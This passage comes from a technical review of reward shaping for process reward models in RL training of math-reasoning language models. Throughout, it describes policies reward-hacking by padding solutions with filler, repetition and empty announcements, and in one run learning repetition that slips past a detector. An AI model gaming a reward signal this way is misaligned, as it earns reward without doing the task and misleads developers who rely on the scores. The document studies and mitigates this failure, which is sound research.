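| Pairwise loss (*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*) | A loss that treats each step separately | False positive rate down from 69.3% to 47.1%; redundancy result up from 49.1 to 53.5 | Ranking of filler against substantive steps |
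| Filler as the losing step (proposal) | Labels that put filler and substance in one class | None yet | The whole method |
| Progress labels (Setlur and colleagues) | Rewards that pay for every step | Policies trained on value rewards opened with filler; over 7 points more accuracy than outcome rewards | Share of filler under each reward |
| Prefix comparisons (Zhou and colleagues) | Length bias and noisy value labels | 57.2% accuracy after training on process rewards alone, against 47.9% for a PRM | Single filler steps |
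| Contrastive labels (Lee and colleagues) | Labels that credit uninformative steps | Redundancy result up from 37.6 to 51.3 | Repetition and opening announcements, separately |
| Attention-based score (Han and colleagues) | Reliance on the text alone | Correlation of 0.42 to 0.50 with rated lack of repetition in wrong solutions | Any score for a single step |

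## Changing how the scores are turned into rewards

A developer who can't retrain a scorer can still change how a system uses its scores. This matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on each step's return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution. When the rewards are raw PRM scores, padding raises this sum, as shown earlier.

### Rules that remove the gain from extra steps

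Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented this failure early in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy with a reward for the right answer plus the PRM's score for every step. After one pass through the training problems, its accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%, whereas rewarding only right answers raised it to 30.6%. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then continued with "Step ready" (0.12) and "Step nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42. The PRM gave the last steps low scores, but they still raised the return because the scores were positive.

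Gao and colleagues proposed two rules. With $r_k$ for the score of step $k$, the reward for that step becomes

$$\text{Clip: } \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0) \qquad\qquad \text{Delta: } r_k - r_{k+1}.$$

Clip gives zero reward to a step that scores above the threshold $\eta$ and a negative reward to a step that scores below it. Under Delta, the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for the answer.

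*Stop Summation* replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one has that lowest score as its return, and later steps have a return of zero.

The three-step solution used earlier to compare aggregation rules has scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. After writing the first step, the policy can either continue with the real second step or write a filler step that scores 0.98 and then continue. The table shows the return of the next step in each case, with $\eta$ set to 0.9 and the reward for the right answer left out.

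| Rule | Real step next | Filler next |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1.30 | 2.28 |
| Clip | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Delta | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Clip, then Delta | −0.30 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Clip and the minimum give this filler step no advantage or disadvantage, but Delta still favours it. The policy update credits a step only with the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score, because that score is subtracted only from the previous step's reward. After any given prefix, Delta therefore pushes the policy towards whichever step the PRM scores higher, so the outrank rate measures how often it pushes towards filler. This happens even though padding the middle of a solution adds nothing to its total reward, which equals the score of its first step.

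The reward for right answers limits the damage from filler. It had a weight of 5 in these experiments, compared with 1 for the step scores, so the filler's advantage of 0.38 disappears if writing it lowers the chance of a right answer by 7.6 percentage points (0.38/5). Filler that doesn't lower this chance would still increase the total reward.

Both rules prevented the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The combination solved only 43 more of the 5,000 problems than training on right answers alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the policies sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, the combination beat training on right answers alone for all six models tested, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

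Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution by hand, for example with steps that read "Step done" or with copies of its last sentence. The padded version could still get a higher return than the original, even with a fixed penalty per step or with the scores divided by the number of steps. Researchers have since tried many other ways to control length. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta alongside corrections like the one in *CoLD*, rewards rescaled with a sigmoid function, and rules that cut off the reward beyond a length limit.

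### How far the minimum rule helps

In practice, *Stop Summation* uses a soft version of the minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

With the paper's $T = 0.1$, the transformed scores of the three real steps add up to 0.636, and one filler step raises the total to 0.642. But 20 filler steps would raise it to 0.72, and 100 would raise it to 0.85, so a policy that writes long solutions could still gain from padding. The rule works much better when a solution contains an obvious error. If the weakest step scores 0.1 instead of 0.6, even 100 filler steps raise the total only from 0.10 to 0.11.

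The paper compared the two kinds of credit on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach the problem without solving it. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3%. Training then failed at step 270, with the empty or irrelevant replies described earlier. Every run that used only the PRM eventually failed like this.

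Giving the run known answers for 800 of its 8,000 problems prevented that failure and raised the average to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with known answers for all 8,000. Most of the difference comes from AMC23, where the policy solved 33 of the 40 problems instead of 24. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0% compared with 45.3%. A general 7-billion-parameter model gained less overall (47.6% compared with 43.8%), but its gain was spread over more benchmarks. The evidence that the minimum stabilises training is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a PRM makes the final policy more accurate.

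Checking responses against known answers also doesn't prevent filler in correct solutions. In a run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive responses with right answers. The answer check had given these responses full reward. Withholding that reward when a repetition detector flagged a response didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

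### Penalties for steps that add nothing

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* penalises repetition directly. It trains small models to answer questions about a given text. A PRM gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. Because this rewards true sentences that contribute nothing, the paper subtracts an information gain penalty of $0.2\,L$ from the reward for a supported sentence that repeats an earlier one. A sentence counts as a repeat if its embedding similarity to the closest earlier sentence is above 0.9, and $L$ is the number of times the solution has repeated that earlier sentence so far.

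In the rectangle solution, a second "So the width is 5 cm" would earn 0.8 instead of 1, and a third would earn 0.6. The reward can't fall below zero, so a repeated step never earns less than writing nothing. Gradual paraphrasing can avoid the larger deductions, because if each new version resembles the previous one more than the original, the count starts again and every repeat loses only 0.2.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this penalty lowered the F1 score of the answers from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of answers supported by the text from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a separate penalty for repeated word sequences lowered F1 to 54.7, so literal repetition seems to have been the bigger problem in these runs.

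*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses no PRM. It rewards a step for raising the log-probability of the right answer above its highest level so far. If a correct solution is longer than the median correct solution to the same problem, it also gets a penalty, which the method divides among the steps:

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{\ell - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{target}}}, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-g_k/\tau}.$$

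Here $\ell$ is the solution's length, $\ell_{\text{target}}$ is the median length, $g_k$ is the change in log-probability from the previous step to step $k$, and $w_k$ is that step's share of the penalty. Suppose, with invented settings, that a solution has 120 tokens, the median is 100, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The total penalty is then 0.2. If the three rectangle steps have gains of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and an announcement has a gain of zero, the announcement receives 47% of the penalty and falls to −0.09. The half-perimeter step receives 14% and falls from 0.6 to 0.57.

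The method cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 9,988 tokens to 4,367 on six benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. Six other methods for shortening responses reached accuracies between 40.3% and 44.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, length fell by half and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. These reductions in length are large, but they don't show how much of the removed text was filler. The method also divides a response into blocks of roughly equal token count, so a short announcement is usually in the same block as useful text, and both get the same penalty.

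Neither paper reports separate results for useful repetition, but the formulas give an idea of how it would fare.

Suppose the policy writes "13 − 8 = 6", rechecks it, and corrects it to "13 − 8 = 5". Because the two sentences are so similar, the embedding rule might treat the correction as a repeat and give it a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. Under the answer-probability rule, the mistake might lower the log-probability from −0.5 to −2.0, and the correction would restore it to −0.5. The correction earns no progress reward because it only regains an earlier level, but its gain of 1.5 over the previous step reduces its weight in the penalty to about a twentieth of filler's. A check that finds no mistake adds little to the probability of the answer, so in a long solution it takes as large a share of the penalty as filler, even if the habit of checking prevents errors elsewhere.

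Late in a long solution, restating that the width is 5 cm can help the policy use the right number. The embedding rule would probably penalise this step. The answer-probability rule would reward the restatement if it made the right answer more likely than after any earlier step, and would treat it as filler if it had no effect.

The answer-probability rule handles both cases better. However, it needs the right answer, so it can only be used in training.

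### Tying step scores to the final answer

The simplest way to combine a PRM with an answer check is a weighted average. One common version weights the mean step score at 0.8 and a correct final answer at 0.2. With the scores used above, the correct three-step solution gets 0.8 × 0.733 + 0.2 = 0.787. A response that consists of a single announcement scored at 0.98, with no answer to the problem, gets almost as much, 0.784.

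*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a blend of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter model. Responses became longer and more repetitive, and average accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO that rewarded only right answers. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found the blend worse than plain GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, at 31.8% compared with 33.7%. Both papers and *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) propose methods that give the PRM a smaller role.

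**VeriGate** uses the PRM only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. If some are right and others wrong, training is ordinary GRPO, which rewards every step of a correct solution equally, including filler, and penalizes every step of a wrong one equally.

When all the solutions are wrong, each step's reward is the sum of its own score and all later scores. VeriGate then subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation to get the step's advantage. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write the step again. This brings back the problem with sums. Suppose two wrong solutions both contain steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, but one opens with an announcement that scores 0.98. The announcement gets an advantage of 1.94, while the first step of the other solution gets 0.59. Even an announcement that scored only 0.1 would get a higher advantage than that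 step.

The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if all the summed rewards for a problem shift or scale together. The proof doesn't cover filler in only some of the solutions, or even a PRM that overrates every step by 0.1, since this adds 1.0 to the sum for the first of ten steps but only 0.1 to the sum for the last.

The gate is still valuable. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the product of its step scores, it solved 14.2% of MATH500 without the gate and 39.6% with it. The full method reached 41.6%, compared with 39.8% for plain GRPO and 44.4% for Dr. GRPO, a variant that also rewards only correct answers. But the gate would have left many problems to the PRM, because after one pass through the MATH training problems, about 40% of them still had no correct solution in the group.

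**PROF**, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses the PRM to choose which solutions to train on. It samples eight solutions, ranks the correct and wrong ones separately by mean step score, and keeps four, favoring correct solutions with high means and wrong solutions with low means. The reward depends only on the answer, so filler can't increase it for a wrong solution, but filler can affect the selection. One filler step raises the mean of the correct solution from 0.733 to 0.795, so that solution is more likely to be kept and reinforced. Filler also raises a wrong solution's mean, so that solution is more likely to be dropped from training instead of penalized. A penalty for solutions with a single step or at least 30 steps rules out extreme lengths.

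PROF reached 51.7% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 39.6% with a smaller one, compared with 49.9% and 37.2% for GRPO, but PROF sampled twice as many solutions. Ranking by the minimum instead of the mean would make padding less useful, and it lowered the larger model's result by only 0.8 points.

PROF's solutions had more steps than GRPO's on MATH500, and a judge model rated them more complete. Rollouts from their steps also succeeded more often on average, but filler could raise that average. For example, if three steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, adding a closing remark with a rate of 1.0 raises the mean from 0.77 to 0.83. Showing whether the extra steps were useful would require counting the redundant ones.

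**VPPO**, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses the PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution, which it takes to be the first step that scores below 0.8. The steps before it earn a reward of 0.5, and tokens in a correct solution earn 1. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and the rewarded part covers a third of each wrong one. The average is then 0.375. Filler gets an advantage of +0.625 in a correct solution, +0.125 before the first error in a wrong one and −0.375 after it. With six correct solutions, the average is 0.79, and even filler before the error gets a negative advantage. (For stronger models, VPPO raises such negative values to zero.)

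Rewarding everything before the error led the policy to split its work into many small steps, because this moved more text into the rewarded part. VPPO therefore doesn't reward the end of the correct prefix, leaving out as many tokens as the prompt contains. With a 25-token prompt and 60 correct tokens, the first 35 earn the reward. Adding an eight-token announcement just before the error raises this to 43, although the announcement itself isn't rewarded. If it came at the start of the solution, it would be rewarded too. The change greatly reduced the number of steps in the experiments, but the formula doesn't completely remove the incentive to add them.

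VPPO improved on GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points for all three models tested. It is also useful with scorers that overrate filler, because a filler step that scores 0.98 and a correct one that scores 0.85 both pass the threshold, so it makes no difference which scores higher.

| Method | Filler in a correct solution | Filler in a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | Same credit as the other steps | Discouraged if another solution is right; can gain credit if all are wrong |
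| PROF | Solution more likely to be reinforced | Solution more likely to escape punishment |
| VPPO | Same credit as the other steps | Can gain credit before the first error; discouraged after it |

None of these methods specifically discourages filler in correct solutions. The stepwise length penalty does, and only in correct solutions, so adding it to one of these methods could help. The combination appears to be untested.

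### Choosing a rule

**For best-of-N**, the rule only has to rank finished solutions. The minimum step score, or its soft version, suits a scorer that judges correctness, and the last step's score suits a value scorer. With the soft minimum, the PRM in *Stop Summation* chose a right answer from 1,024 candidates on 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Delta is unsuitable because its total is just the first step's score. The system should also reject candidates without a final answer, since a candidate that contains only an announcement can have the highest minimum. Afterwards, the developer should delete the filler from a sample of candidates, score them again and count how often the choice changes.

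These rules offer little help with **step search**. Subtracting a shared starting score leaves the candidates' order unchanged. If the prefix already contains a step that scored 0.6, the running minimum makes candidates at 0.95 and 0.98 tie. Clip also produces a tie when both are above the threshold, which is better than choosing filler but requires another rule to break the tie. An embedding check can remove repeated steps before ranking, but it would miss announcements. A scorer that often ranks filler first therefore needs retraining before anyone uses it for search. The retrained scorer should then be remeasured for how often it ranks filler first among a full set of proposals, with ties counted separately.

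**For reinforcement learning**, the choice depends mainly on how many problems have known answers.

| Known answers | Rule to try first | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | Reward for right answers, with VPPO for wrong solutions | Filler in correct solutions |
| Some problems | Minimum credit plus the known answers | Repetitive solutions with right answers |
| None | Minimum credit, with frequent checks and early stopping | Empty or irrelevant replies |

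VPPO comes first because it doesn't depend on the order of high-scoring steps, though it hasn't been shown to outperform the alternatives in a direct comparison. PROF's gains over GRPO were about as large, but the two papers used different models and training problems. If correct solutions contain too much filler, a stepwise length penalty is worth adding, with a check that the policy still corrects its mistakes.

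After changing the rule, the developer should recompute the outrank rate from the rewards that the policy receives, because the raw scores haven't changed. With Clip, many pairs will tie and the rate may move towards 50%, which here means that the rewards favour neither step. For VPPO, the shares of correct steps below the threshold and wrong steps above it are more relevant. On wrong solutions from ProcessBench, the 0.8 threshold found the exact first error in 63.2% of cases and placed it too late in 7.3%. These figures may change as the policy's writing changes, so the developer should check them on the policy's own solutions during training.

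Scoring a policy with a second PRM that was not used in training can show whether the policy is exploiting the first. On hard problems, Agrawal and colleagues compared a policy trained with VeriGate to one trained on the product of its step scores. The product-trained policy averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but 0.03 on the Math-Shepherd PRM, while the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.
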